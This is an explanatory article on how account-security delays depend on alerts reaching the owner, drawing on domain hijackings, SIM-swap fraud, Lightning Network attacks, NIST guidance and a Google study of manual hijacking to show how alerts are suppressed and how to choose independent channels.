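# Keeping owner alerts out of attackers' reach during security delays

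## Why a waiting period depends on the owner being told

Many online services wait hours or days before carrying out a risky action, such as a large transfer, a password reset or a change of ownership. The delay gives the account's real owner a chance to cancel a request that came from an intruder. Cryptocurrency exchanges, some banks and the companies that register internet domain names use such delays. But an owner who doesn't know about the request can't cancel it, and an intruder can often keep the warning from reaching the owner. AI agents, programs that act with a person's permissions, raise the same problem, because an outsider who hijacks one may gain control of the mailbox where the warnings arrive.

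Two intrusions into one account in May 2008 show how much can depend on a single email. Comcast, then the second largest internet provider in the United States, kept about 200 domain names in an account at Network Solutions, a registrar (a company that registers domain names and keeps their settings). The fullest description of the intrusions is in *Measures to Protect Domain Registration Services Against Exploitation or Misuse* (2009), by the security committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. On 28 May attackers got into the account and changed some of Comcast's contact details. Comcast's staff received an email about the change and restored the correct ones.

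The attackers then returned and changed comcast.net's settings in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the servers behind a name. The new settings sent the site's visitors to the attackers' own page. Email relies on the same directory, and both contact addresses in Comcast's registration record were on Comcast's own domains, so the registrar's messages about this second change could not reach Comcast.

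Accounts differ on how long this lasted. The Register (2008) reported that engineers restored the settings after about three hours. In the *Wired* account quoted by the ICANN committee, the attackers were in control from about 11 p.m. until 4 or 5 a.m., and some customers still couldn't reach their webmail late the next morning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comcast Hackers Sentenced to Prison* (2010), about five million people connected to the site each day at the time, and Comcast lost roughly $90,000.

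How the attackers got in remains in dispute. According to the indictment, as summarised in Dark Reading's *'Kryogeniks' gang redirected traffic to its own Web page in 2008*, they phoned Network Solutions twice and sent it an email from a hacked Comcast mailbox. Network Solutions denied anyone had tricked its staff and said somebody had used the customer's login. If the indictment is right, the attackers controlled at least one Comcast mailbox from early on, yet the first warning still reached Comcast's staff.

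The two intrusions are useful to compare because they involved the same company, registrar, account and attackers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the second change did far more damage and came so late in the evening that a delivered email might have gone unread until morning.

### Takeover, delay and alert

Comcast suffered an account takeover. *Preventing Account Takeovers on Centralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Mirani, Kaoudis and Sultanik, 2025), a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses the term for an attacker's taking unauthorised ownership of an account. Attackers do this with a reused password, a fake login page, or malicious software that copies a live session. Some use a SIM swap, in which they persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card they hold. In each case, the attacker can end up sending requests that look to the service as if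 they came from the owner, the person or organisation entitled to control the account.

A security delay is a fixed wait between requesting a risky action and its execution, during which the owner can cancel it. Mirani and colleagues recommend a delay of at least 24 hours, and up to a week for the most sensitive cases, after events such as a new password, a changed email address or a newly approved withdrawal address. Their version mostly freezes withdrawals after the suspicious event, whereas other services delay the requested action itself. Both approaches are meant to stall an intruder while the legitimate user notices and secures the account.

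Cancelling a request while it is still pending leaves nothing to clean up. If a service instead acts at once and tries to reverse its mistakes later, reversal is often slow or impossible. In June 2008 a different group of attackers altered the DNS settings of several of ICANN's own domains. ICANN's staff spotted the change themselves, and the registrar corrected it soon after they called. The false settings still lingered around the world for an estimated 24 to 48 hours, because DNS servers keep copies of what they last looked up. A cryptocurrency withdrawal is usually irreversible.

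An owner alert is a message telling the owner that somebody has requested a risky action or changed a setting. The alert channel is the whole path to the owner, such as an email address and the servers behind it, a phone number, an app or a postal address. Whether the alert arrives depends on the attacker's reach, which is everything the attacker can read, change, delete or answer after a given compromise. Suppression is any act that keeps an alert from being delivered, seen or understood. Comcast's attackers suppressed the second round of emails, whether or not they meant to. The ICANN committee thought that many attackers knew registrars preferred email for such notices and often tried to stop its delivery by changing DNS settings. It found that registrars relied too heavily on unconfirmed email.

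Both Comcast emails reported changes that had already taken effect, so the second change could block the email reporting it. If Network Solutions had held the DNS change for a day and emailed Comcast as soon as it was requested, Comcast's email would still have been working. So a delay can protect an alert, at least against an attacker who can block it only through the change being delayed. An attacker who can delete messages from the owner's inbox can remove the alert during the delay.

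### The chain from alert to cancellation

For an owner to stop a held action, the alert has to arrive, the owner has to notice it before the wait runs out, and the owner then needs a way to cancel that works. As probabilities:

P(stopped by owner) = P(delivered) × P(noticed in time, given delivery) × P(able to stop, given notice)

The first term, the probability that an alert is delivered, falls if an attacker blocks the alert or the provider never sends it. As a hypothetical example, if 90% of alerts arrive, owners notice 70% of those in time, and 95% of the owners who notice can cancel, then owners stop about 60% of attacks (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60).

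A longer wait mainly raises the middle term, the chance of noticing in time. People who would have missed a one-day deadline may meet a five-day one. The benefit depends on the first term, as the table shows. In it, a longer wait raises the middle term from 0.7 to 0.9, and the last term stays at 0.95. All the figures are invented.

| P(delivered) | Stopped, shorter wait | Stopped, longer wait | Gain |
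|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of delivery is zero, the product is zero however long the wait. Even with an unlimited wait, in which every owner who receives an alert eventually reads it, the product cannot exceed P(delivered) × P(able to stop). The bottom row assumes that the attacker suppresses alerts for the whole wait. If the attacker can block mail for only a few hours, a provider that keeps resending the alert over several days may get it through, in which case the longer wait also improves delivery.

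The number in the first column should reflect delivery during a takeover, and it is easy to set too high. Most alerts concern things that owners did themselves, so a provider that counts deliveries across all alerts will find that nearly all of them arrive. Mirani and colleagues point out that an intruder may have got into the account by compromising the owner's email or text messages, which would also make the alert less likely to reach the owner. Sending the alert over several channels helps only if some of them are outside the attacker's reach.

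Panix, a New York internet provider, lost its domain name in January 2005 despite a security delay. ICANN's *Domain Name Hijacking* (2005) reconstructs the case. A hijacker applied through a reseller to move panix.com from one registrar, Dotster, to another, Melbourne IT, and the reseller didn't ask Panix for approval as required. The transfer rules gave Dotster five days to cancel the move and let it choose whether to contact the customer. Dotster received notice of the pending transfer but did not tell Panix, and the transfer went through. Thousands of customers lost service, and more than 40 hours passed before the correct settings were restored.

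Five days would probably have been enough for someone at Panix to object if the company had been told about the transfer, but without a notice, even fifty days would not have improved its chances. The committee also noted that a domain lock, which Panix did not have, could have prevented the transfer without any alert. It recommended that registrars investigate whether mandatory notices would reduce hijackings.

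Physical security uses a similar calculation. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method developed at Sandia Laboratories for estimating whether a security system can respond in time to interrupt an intruder. In the textbook appendix *EASI Model*, the chance of an alarm depends on the probability of detecting the intruder and the probability of communicating the detection to the response force. The chance of interruption then depends on the response to the alarm. Dotster's lapse was a communication failure, because the registrar knew about the request but the only people with a reason to object were unaware of it.

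The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same reasoning to barriers in its guidance on protecting nuclear sites. Barriers can delay an intruder before detection, but only delay after the first detection helps the response. If an intruder drills through a thick wall unobserved, the time spent drilling doesn't help responders. Ross Anderson's *Locks and Alarms* (2020) describes a gang that drilled through 20 inches of concrete at a safe deposit company in London's Hatton Garden in 2015 and left with £14 million in diamonds. The ringleader had posed as a phone engineer to tamper with the security system, then used a jammer to block the alarm signal.

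### What a delay can do in silence

A delay can protect an account even if nobody tells the owner, although the argument so far, taken to its extreme, would rule this out.

The provider can use the delay to make its own inquiries. Since 30 October 2024, UK payment firms have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the FCA, the British financial regulator. The rules target scams in which the victim is tricked into sending the money personally. Such a victim already knows about the payment, so an alert that it is pending would add nothing, and much of the benefit has to come from the firm's inquiries. The government explained in its policy note *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* that firms may need more time to contact the customer or relevant third parties.

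Under the draft law described in Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*, the firm still had to tell the payer about the delay as soon as possible, give a reason, and ask for any information it needed. A provider's checks also help only if the provider makes them. Dotster had five days, but no check of its own stopped the transfer.

Owners sometimes discover an attack without being sent an alert. The best evidence comes from Mozambique, in Securelist's *Large-scale SIM swap fraud*. Fraudsters there moved victims' phone numbers to new SIM cards, intercepted the banks' one-time passwords and emptied accounts, often trying to transfer the money within minutes. The country's largest bank had an average of 17.2 such cases a month. The mobile operators then let banks check whether a number had recently changed SIM cards. Most participating banks now block transactions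 from a number for 48 hours after a change, and some for 72. Victims don't need an alert from the bank to notice the swap, because a phone number works on only one SIM card at a time and their own phones lose service. The block gives them time to find out why. Securelist reported almost no further cases at the banks that adopted the system.

That is a large effect for a delay with no alert, although Securelist gives no monthly count for the period afterwards. The phone's loss of service largely serves as an alert, and the attacker cannot prevent it, because stealing the number causes it. But the signal is ambiguous. Victims usually assume a network fault until they see that people nearby have service, and some fraudsters wait until the target is abroad, where sorting out the problem takes longer.

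Other takeovers give the owner less to notice. The programming website Perl.com changed hands without its owner's knowledge, and *The Hijacking of Perl.com* (2021), by brian d foy, reconstructs the likely sequence. The attackers compromised the registration in September. ICANN's rules forbid a transfer within 60 days of a change to the contact information, so they waited until December to move the domain to another registrar. They left its DNS settings alone, which kept the website running, so nobody had reason to look. Volunteers noticed only on 27 January, after a second transfer, when the site began to disappear. The case shows that attackers can wait out a two-month delay unnoticed, but not whether an alert would have worked, because foy does not record whether anyone tried to notify the owner.

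The Perl.com case also shows that a delay won't put off every attacker, since whoever took the domain was in no hurry. Someone who needs the money within minutes, before the victim recovers a phone number, may well abandon an account that is frozen for two days. That could explain why SIM-swap fraud nearly disappeared at the Mozambican banks, but alert victims could explain it equally well, and nothing in Securelist's report separates the two. Some of the deterred fraud probably moved elsewhere, since hijackings of WhatsApp accounts rose after the banks adopted the block.

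Let A be the probability that the owner stops the action because of the alert, and q the probability that one of these other routes stops it when the alert has failed. The overall chance of stopping it is then A + (1 − A) × q. If A is 0.60 and q is 0.2, both invented figures, the total is 0.68. If the attacker suppresses the alert, the total falls to 0.2. A longer wait can still raise q by giving fraud staff more time or the owner more chances to notice the problem, but only if the staff are looking or the attacker has left something to notice.

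A delay protects an account only if somebody able to stop the action learns of it before the wait ends, or if the attacker gives up first. That person can find out through a fraud check or by luck, but a provider that relies on the owner to object has to notify the owner while the action is still pending.

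## Choosing alert channels the attacker does not control

No alert channel works against every attacker. A text message may be the best way to warn someone whose mailbox an intruder is reading, but it is useless if the intruder has taken over the phone number. A provider therefore has to choose channels with a particular compromise in mind. It can list everything that compromise would put within the attacker's reach and rule out any channel on the list.

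An attacker who has the password to the owner's mailbox can read and delete whatever arrives there. They can also request password resets from other services and collect the links. That rules out email and any messaging app that an emailed link can unlock. A text message, a letter or a call to a relative could still get through.

The table applies this procedure to five common compromises. "Lost" means the attacker can delete the alert or receive it instead of the owner. "Open" means the compromise alone doesn't affect the channel. "Depends" means the outcome varies with the service or the owner's settings. Each row assumes the attacker has only the thing named and hasn't replaced the owner's contact details.

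| Compromise | Email | Text message | App notification | Voice call | Post | Trusted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen web session | Open | Open | Depends | Open | Open | Open |
| Mailbox | Lost | Open | Depends | Open | Open | Open |
| Phone number | Depends | Lost | Depends | Lost | Open | Open |
| Unlocked phone | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Open | Open |
| Email domain | Lost | Open | Depends | Open | Open | Depends |

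An attacker with a stolen web session is logged in to the service as the owner. Notifications on the owner's phone keep working unless the service lets a logged-in user turn them off without proving their identity again. If malware copied the session from the owner's computer and is still running there, the attacker can probably open the owner's webmail, so the mailbox row also applies.

Most of the other uncertain cells come from password resets. An attacker who controls the mailbox or the email domain may be able to reset a messaging app's password and log the owner out. Someone who has taken the phone number may be able to reset the mailbox password by text, or take over the owner's account on an app such as WhatsApp that identifies people by their numbers. If an attacker takes the email domain, alerting a trusted colleague doesn't help if the colleague's address is on the same domain.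 A hijacked AI agent would need its own row, which would count as lost every channel its permissions let it control.

The rows also differ in how easily the owner can discover the compromise without an alert. Owners soon notice that a phone is missing, and a phone loses service when its number is stolen. An intruder in a mailbox may leave no visible sign, so that compromise is the most important to plan for.

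Unfortunately, email is also the channel that services use most. In *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues (2026) examined 100 popular services for logs and notifications that would reveal an intruder's login. Only 37 sent any notification. Most of those used email, and one sent a text message. Four of the 37 had no log on their website where the owner could look up the login, so an intruder who deleted the email would remove the only evidence.

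Their tests covered logins, and services may be more careful with riskier events. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update Processes* (2025) found that most of the websites it covered sent an email or a text after a password change, though some sent nothing. The preference for email seems to hold more widely, as Rao and Sonkeri (2025) also reported it in *Lost & Found*, from an audit of how 22 websites handle account recovery.

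Attackers often get into an account through the owner's email. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025) tested 50 major websites to see which credentials were enough to get into an account, including by resetting the password. On accounts without two-factor authentication, access to the owner's email was enough at 44 of 49 websites, and access to text messages was enough at 31. With two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a texted code, email access was enough at 6 of 33 websites and text message access at 9. But an attacker who had the owner's phone, with email on it, could get into accounts at all 33.

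Wang and colleagues conclude that websites should avoid sending alerts through channels they also use to check identity. Taken literally, this would leave many services with no way to alert the owner, since 44 of the 48 websites with passwords used email for resets. It makes more sense to keep sending email alerts, because some attackers don't control the mailbox, but to assume the alerts give no protection against attackers who do.

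### Channels that fail together

Ruling out channels one at a time can miss the links between them. An owner may give a bank two email addresses when the password for the second can be reset through the first. Texts and app notifications look like separate channels but usually arrive on the same phone.

One way to find such links is to draw a *user account access graph*, introduced in a 2019 paper, in which arrows show which of a person's accounts, devices and credentials give access to which others. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a phone displays incoming texts on its lock screen and a texted code can reset the owner's email password. The graph has one arrow from the locked phone to the texts and another from the texts to the mailbox, so a thief with the phone can take over the mailbox without knowing the phone's PIN.

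The same reasoning shows which alerts an attacker can suppress together. Suppose a service alerts the owner by email and by text, and a texted code can reset the mailbox. Let M mean that the attacker has the mailbox password, N the phone number, and H the owner's unlocked handset. The attacker can suppress the email with M or N, and the text with N or H. Suppressing both therefore takes:

(M or N) and (N or H) = N or (M and H)

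An attacker who controls the phone number (N) can suppress the first two alerts. If the handset (H) is logged in to the mailbox, as most people's phones are, control of the handset is also enough, so the condition becomes N or H. An attacker can suppress a letter only by getting at the owner's post (L), so adding a letter changes the condition to (N or H) and L. The attacker then needs two different kinds of access to keep all three alerts from the owner.

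Wang and colleagues used this kind of simplification to find faults in two-factor logins. If a website asks for a password and a texted code, but lets a texted code reset the password, the code alone opens the account. They found that a single credential of this sort opened the account at 12 of the 33 websites.

Hidden links seem to be common, though the evidence comes from small groups. Hammann and colleagues drew graphs for 20 people, mostly in their twenties, and seven had at least one loop, in which a chain of accounts leads back to its starting point. Three of the loops consisted of two mailboxes that could each reset the other. An attacker who got into either mailbox could take the other, so sending alerts to both would not provide two independent channels. In eight of the 20 set-ups, the phone gave access to more of the graph than anything else.

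Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, surveyed 185 Google and Apple users and calculated how many devices each could lose before losing access to their account. For example, a user who can sign in with either a phone alone or a remembered password plus a tablet would keep access after losing one of the devices, but not both. Many participants would have lost access if they had lost a single device.

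The study was about lockouts, but an owner who loses the only device that can open an account often loses the alerts as well. Büttner and Gruschka also point out that a provider can't tell which device each login or recovery method depends on. A provider with an email address and a mobile number on file may therefore count them as two channels even though the owner receives both on the same phone. When the owner registers these details, the provider could ask which would still work if the owner no longer had the phone.

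An organisation can have the same problem with its email domain. Mau (2025), in *Keys to the (SaaS) kingdom*, describes an attack that the security firm CyberCX investigated in May 2025. The attacker convinced a registrar that forged identity documents, including passports, came from the domain's owner. After gaining control of the domain, the attacker changed its DNS settings to send incoming email to the attacker's server. The attacker could then request and receive password resets and login links for the company's other accounts.

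CyberCX linked several incidents to the same attacker, who stole data and attempted extortion in more than one. In at least one incident, the attacker did not forward the diverted messages to the real mail servers, so staff would not have received them. The attacker did not need anyone's email password. An alert to five managers at such a company would go to five addresses but still rely on a single channel. Comcast's contact addresses had the same weakness in 2008, except that these attackers could also read the diverted mail.

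Mau recommends a registry lock, which blocks changes to a domain until somebody authenticates properly, partly through an out-of-band channel. Such a channel is separate from the session, device or software used to make the request. SEAL, a group that has helped many cryptocurrency projects after domain thefts, advises owners to use a separate email address for their registrar account, to avoid "recursive dependencies". For the separation to work, that address has to be on another domain, and its password must not be resettable through the domain it protects.

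Even so, the owner's choice of channels can't fix every weakness. According to SEAL, thieves sometimes trick or bribe a registrar's support staff into moving a domain, and customers of several large registrars have reported losing domains with no warning. If the attacker has help inside the company that sends the alerts, every channel in the table may fail at once.

### How much a second channel adds

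Suppose, as a made-up example, that attackers suppress each of two alert channels in 20% of takeovers. If the channels fail independently, attackers suppress both in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of takeovers. If the channels always fail together, for example because the attacker has stolen the phone that receives both alerts, attackers suppress both in 20% of takeovers, and the second channel adds no protection.

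Most real pairs probably lie somewhere between. Let c be the share of takeovers in which a common cause suppresses both channels, and r the chance that each fails separately in the remaining cases. Then:

P(one channel fails) = c + (1 − c) × r

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × r²

If c is 10% and each channel still fails 20% of the time overall, r is about 11%, and both channels fail in about 11% of takeovers. A common cause behind only half of each channel's failures makes joint failure almost three times as likely as with independent channels.

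Money for a third channel is better spent on one that fails independently of the first two. If the first two alerts always fail together, 20% of the time, another app on the same phone would fail with them, and the chance that every alert fails would stay at 20%. A letter that also fails 20% of the time, but independently, would cut that chance to 4%, provided it arrives before the delay ends.

The owner's chance of stopping an attack depends on at least one alert arriving. This happens in 96% of takeovers if the channels are independent, and in 80% if they always fail together. Using the earlier figures for noticing in time (70%) and being able to cancel (95%), owners stop about 64% of attacks with independent channels and 53% with channels that fail together.

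A fixed percentage for each channel can mislead, however, because the way somebody made a request often shows which channels to discount. Someone who has just reset a password through an emailed link must have access to the mailbox. That person is either the owner, who doesn't need the warning, or an attacker, who can delete it. The email might still help if the owner reads it first, but the provider should plan as though it will fail.

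Rao and Sonkeri recommend sending an alert to the recovery method and any active session when somebody begins an account recovery, and to every channel once the recovery succeeds. A service that holds recoveries for a few days should alert the owner on every channel when the hold starts, because the owner can't cancel a recovery that has already gone through.

### What NIST requires

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include some of this reasoning. Section 4.6 of the authentication volume, SP 800-63B-4, covers notices about events such as an account recovery or the addition of a new login method. The provider can send these notices to a postal address, an email address, a phone number that takes texts or voice messages, or an app that receives push notifications.

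NIST requires providers to support at least two notification addresses for each account. Owners don't have to register two, but providers should encourage them to keep several. If the provider has checked the owner's real-world identity, it must have validated at least one address during that check.

Each notice has to go to every address on file except postal ones. An attacker who controls one mailbox therefore can't pick it as the only destination. A letter becomes compulsory in three situations:

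- The account has no other kind of notification address.
- The notice concerns the recovery of an account at the highest of NIST's three levels of login security.
- The notice concerns an account recovery, and the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code.

The last rule covers the emailed reset link described above. Whoever recovered the account has just received a code at that address, so if that person is an attacker, a notice sent only there would go to an inbox the attacker can read.

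But the rule depends on how many addresses an account has, not on whether they are independent. Suppose a thief has the owner's unlocked phone, and the account has an email address, a mobile number and a postal address on file. If the owner hasn't been through an identity check, a single texted code can be enough to recover the account. The provider would have to send notices to the email address and the mobile number, both of which the thief can read on the phone. It would not have to send a letter, because the account has another address besides the one that received the code.

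Every notice must include clear instructions and contact information for recipients who say the event wasn't their doing. Under section 4.6, providers should let owners change their notification addresses if they have logged in at the middle security level or above, or at the lowest level if the account offers nothing stronger. The section doesn't require providers to notify the old address or to wait before the new one takes effect.

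### Telling someone besides the owner

NIST also allows notices to go to a person the owner has designated. Some evidence suggests that other people already alert owners informally. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite Shay and colleagues' survey of 294 people about account hijacking. Only 29% of participants had heard about a compromise from the provider, and most learned of it from other people who had noticed something suspicious.

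Friends can notice strange messages from a hijacked account, but they can't see a pending transfer, so a trusted contact can help with a held action only if the provider tells them about it. The provider should use contact details it already has for that person, because a request sent through the owner's phone or mailbox could fail along with the owner's own alerts.

A trusted contact needs time to pass an alert on to the owner. NIST lets owners name trusted associates who can receive account recovery codes for them, and allows an extra 24 hours for the associate to hand over a code. With a one-day hold, a contact who took that long would be too late. A contact who receives only alerts needs no codes and no power to open the account, so a bad choice of contact is less dangerous. The contact should speak to the owner directly, because a thief with the unlocked phone could answer a text and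 say everything was fine.

The larger problem is that the attacker may be someone the owner trusts. Bhattacharya and colleagues pay particular attention to abusive relationships, in which a partner may have access to the victim's devices and email. If that partner is also the trusted contact, the alert goes to the attacker. Naming a contact therefore has to be optional, and a relative who lives elsewhere may be safer than someone in the same household.

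Companies usually have administrators to alert, but an attacker may be able to become one. In at least one incident Mau describes, the attacker used control of the domain to add an outside account as a top-level administrator of a company's Atlassian workplace software, which would have let them remove all the other administrators. The attacker also used emails from Microsoft's password reset page to find out which accounts had administrator roles. A company can guard against this by keeping at least one administrator's phone number or outside email address on file.

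### Software that watches for the owner

Software can also keep watch, and the Lightning Network, a system for faster Bitcoin payments, depends on this. Two people open a payment channel by locking up bitcoin together. They then privately record how much belongs to each, without publishing every payment on Bitcoin's public ledger. Either person can close the channel by publishing the latest division of the money.

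A dishonest partner could publish an older division of the money that was more favourable to them. To prevent this, the system imposes a security delay in which the other partner can dispute the closure and take all the money. The delay is a set number of blocks, the batches of transactions that Bitcoin adds to its ledger about every ten minutes. Several programs default to 144 blocks, about a day. Nobody alerts the victim, so the victim's own software has to keep reading the ledger to spot the false closure.

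Riard and Naumenko (2020), in *Time-Dilation Attacks on the Lightning Network*, showed how an attacker can defeat this by controlling what the software reads. The attacker first makes sure that the victim's Bitcoin program is connected only to machines the attacker controls, so that all its information about the ledger comes from the attacker. The attacker then passes on genuine blocks, but late. The standard Bitcoin program looks for an extra connection if it receives no block for 30 minutes, so the attacker delivers a block just before each deadline.

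Every half hour, the real network adds about three blocks and the victim receives one, so the victim falls two blocks further behind. After 36 hours the victim is 144 blocks behind, which matches the paper's simulation. The attacker can then publish the false closure. By the time it appears in the victim's copy of the ledger, the real dispute period is over. Other versions of the attack target payments in transit, which have shorter deadlines, and some need only about two hours of isolation.

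The victim can't easily tell this attack from normal delays between blocks. Blocks arrive irregularly, and about seven a day take longer than 30 minutes even without an attack, so an alarm for late blocks would often be false. In the simulation, a natural gap in the blocks broke the isolation and stopped the attack only about 7% of the time. Owners waiting for ordinary alerts have a similar problem, because an inbox with no warnings looks the same whether nothing has happened or someone has deleted them.

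Smaller wallet programs were easier to isolate. They typically connected to eight servers at random, and only about 50 honest servers of the right kind existed. If an attacker added 500 more, the chance that all eight belonged to the attacker was (500/550)⁸, or about 47%. One honest server among the eight would have prevented the isolation, but connecting to eight gave limited protection when the attacker ran most of the available servers.

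One defence is a watchtower, a separate computer that monitors the ledger on the owner's behalf. It has its own connection to Bitcoin, so the attacker would have to isolate it as well. It can also respond to a false closure without waiting for the owner. This is a considerable advantage over an alert, because an isolated owner who learned of the attack might still be unable to send a response to the network. *A Survey of Layer-Two Blockchain Protocols* (2022) likewise concludes that a solution has to both detect and counter the attack.

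Riard and Naumenko note that their defences are much weaker against an attacker who controls the victim's internet provider. Such an attacker could also reach a watchtower on the same home connection, so the watchtower needs to connect through a different provider.

Specialist companies usually run watchtowers, so the owner also has to trust the company to act. Riard and Naumenko suggest that a friend's wallet could watch instead. They think this would suit people who already trust each other, such as a family, because the friend would learn which transactions belonged to the owner.

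A company could use the same idea for ordinary accounts. A small program, running on a separate computer under a separate login, could check the bank's list of pending transfers every hour and phone someone when a new one appeared. It would need permission to view transfers but not to make them. An attacker could not stop the program by deleting the bank's emails, but one who could revoke its login might, so it should also raise an alarm when it can't check the list.

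### Cost, privacy and stale addresses

Post is the only channel that stays open in every row of the first table, but it is often too slow. NIST lets a recovery code stay valid for 21 days if it is posted within the contiguous United States, compared with 24 hours by email and ten minutes by text. These limits are not delivery times, but they give a rough idea of how much slower post is. A letter is little use during a one-day hold but could work well during a two-week one.

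| Channel | Likely to fail along with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Backup mailboxes and apps that reset by email | Attackers often have the mailbox already |
| Text message | Calls to the same number, apps on the same phone | Attackers can take over the number |
| App notification | Texts and email on the same phone | The owner has to keep the app installed |
| Voice call | Texts to the same number | People may not answer |
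| Post | Other mail to the same household | Slow and comparatively expensive |
| Trusted person | Colleagues on the same email domain | Loss of privacy, and the person may be the attacker |

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification* (2025) reviews research on warning large numbers of people about security flaws in their systems. Email had the best coverage, despite high bounce rates, spam filters and recipients who paid little attention. One study found that post could be effective but was costly. Those warnings mostly came from strangers, so a bank emailing its own customers should do better. The cost of post is still hard to justify for every password change, but a letter costs very little compared with the value of a house being sold or a pension being transferred.

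Alerts sent by post can also be intercepted. The paper on *user account access graphs* gives the example of an attacker who can open the owner's physical mailbox and take credentials sent there. Someone in the same household could take a mailed warning just as easily.

Each additional channel also gives the provider more personal data to protect. Hammann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a participant refused to give websites a mobile number because the sites might not be trustworthy. A provider can reduce this risk by using the extra contact details only for security alerts and by including little information in those alerts. For example, a trusted contact can tell the owner to check the account without knowing the size of a transfer.

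Alert addresses also go out of date, and often nobody notices until they are needed. *SoK: Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* (Blessing, Hugenroth et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who lists a work or university mailbox as a backup and later leaves. It also cites a 2018 report from Google that 10% of users failed identity checks by email or text, some because they had lost access to the address.

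Suppose one address in ten is dead, whether or not an attack is under way. A channel that attackers suppress 20% of the time would then fail 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Two independent channels would both fail in about 8% of takeovers instead of 4%, canceling part of the benefit of a second channel.

Some providers regularly remind users of the recovery details on file, and NIST recommends a yearly reminder to review recovery contacts. A reminder sent only to the main mailbox won't reveal that a backup address has stopped working. Providers would do better to send a test message to each address and ask the owner to confirm that it arrived.

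One participant in the study by Hammann and colleagues moved to another country and lost their old phone number. They discovered the problem when they tried to log in to their email and needed a code that went to that number. Both of their email accounts depended on it, and both stayed locked for 30 days.

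## Protecting the owner's contact details from being changed first

An intruder who can't get into the owner's mailbox may be able to bypass it. Suppose a service lets anyone who is logged in change the account's email address. The intruder replaces the owner's address with one they control and then requests a large transfer. The service starts its three-day wait and sends the alert to the intruder.

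The contact details of record are the addresses and phone numbers a service holds for reaching the owner. Replacing them suppresses alerts more thoroughly than most other methods. An intruder who is reading the owner's email has to delete each warning before the owner sees it, but if the intruder has replaced the address, the first alert and every reminder go to the intruder instead. An intruder who has also replaced the phone number can answer when fraud staff call to check and tell them the transfer is fine.

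The earlier table of compromises lists most channels as still able to reach an owner after an attacker steals their web session, but it assumes the attacker hasn't changed the owner's contact details. If the stolen session allows such changes, the attacker can cut off nearly all of those channels from a settings page.

To keep alerts from reaching the owner, an intruder must first change the owner's contact details. When the intruder requests that change, the service still has the owner's real address and can use it to report the change. Comcast's staff got such an email in 2008, after the first intrusion, and restored the correct details.

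### What hijackers did at Google

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014), by Bursztein, Benko and colleagues at Google and the University of California, San Diego, measured this tactic. It studied manual hijacking, in which a person rather than automated software works through a stolen account. Manual hijacking was rare, at about nine cases a day per million active users. The researchers compared 600 hijackings from October 2011 with 575 from November 2012 to see how hijackers kept control of accounts.

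Hijackers changed recovery options, such as the secondary email address, phone number or secret question, in 60% of cases in 2011 and 21% a year later. In the meantime, Google had improved its recovery process so that owners who got their accounts back could undo the hijacker's changes and restore deleted mail. Mass deletion of email, which had accompanied 46% of hijackers' password changes, fell to 1.6%. The researchers believe hijackers stopped deleting email because it no longer worked, and they report that the drop in recovery changes followed the same improvement.

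Chance would move figures from samples of this size by only about four percentage points, so the drop is real. Its cause is less certain, because the study compares one month with another and Google was changing its defences throughout. The researchers also picked the 2012 accounts from owners' recovery claims, which leaves out hijackings that the owner never noticed.

Most of these hijackers wanted to email the victim's contacts, typically with a story about being mugged abroad and needing a loan. That took at least two rounds of messages and often a day or two, and changing the recovery options delayed the owner's return. A thief waiting for a held transfer has a stronger motive to change those options, because a single alert can stop the theft if the owner reads it in time.

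Replacing the recovery details also makes it harder for the owner to get back in. Google account owners with a phone number on file recovered their accounts 81% of the time, and a secondary email address worked 75% of the time. When Google had neither and fell back on secret questions or manual review, the success rate was 14%. An intruder who replaces both the phone number and the email address may leave the owner with only those fallback methods.

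If a service holds one address per account and alerts only the current one, and intruders replace that address in 21% of takeovers, at most 79% of alerts can reach the owner. With the earlier invented figures for noticing in time (70%) and being able to cancel (95%), owners would stop at most 53% of attacks. If intruders replace the address in 60% of takeovers, owners would stop at most 27%.

Some hijackers preferred not to lock the owner out. The researchers call a lockout "a double-edged sword" because it slows the owner down but gives the provider a clear sign of trouble. In the 2012 sample, hijackers had set up forwarding rules in 15% of accounts and changed the reply address to a lookalike account in 26%. Neither change affects the owner's contact details on record, so neither would trigger a notice that those details had changed.

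Hijackers also tried turning on two-factor authentication with their own phones, so that Google would ask the owner for a code that only the hijacker received. The researchers collected 300 of the phone numbers used for this in 2012. Hijackers later abandoned the tactic because it didn't work.

### Guarding the change itself

The simplest defence is to alert the old address whenever somebody asks to replace it. The message should explain what is changing and how to object. NIST's guidelines don't require this. Even then, a single notice may not be enough, because owners may take "your email address has been updated" for routine mail or a scam. If they miss it, every later alert goes to the intruder.

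Holding the change gives the owner more protection. The service records the request, tells the old address, and waits several days before the new address takes effect. Until then, all alerts still go to the owner. The new address also can't receive password reset links, which matters because the intruder may have only a stolen session that will soon expire. If the owner objects, the service drops the request and has nothing to restore. Mirani and colleagues recommend freezing withdrawals after an email address is changed. This gives some of the same protection, but it leaves the intruder's address in place, so the service must also keep alerting the old one.

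A service can go further and keep sending security alerts to the old address after the owner starts getting mail at the new one. One way to do this is to handle every replacement by adding the new address and removing the old one much later.

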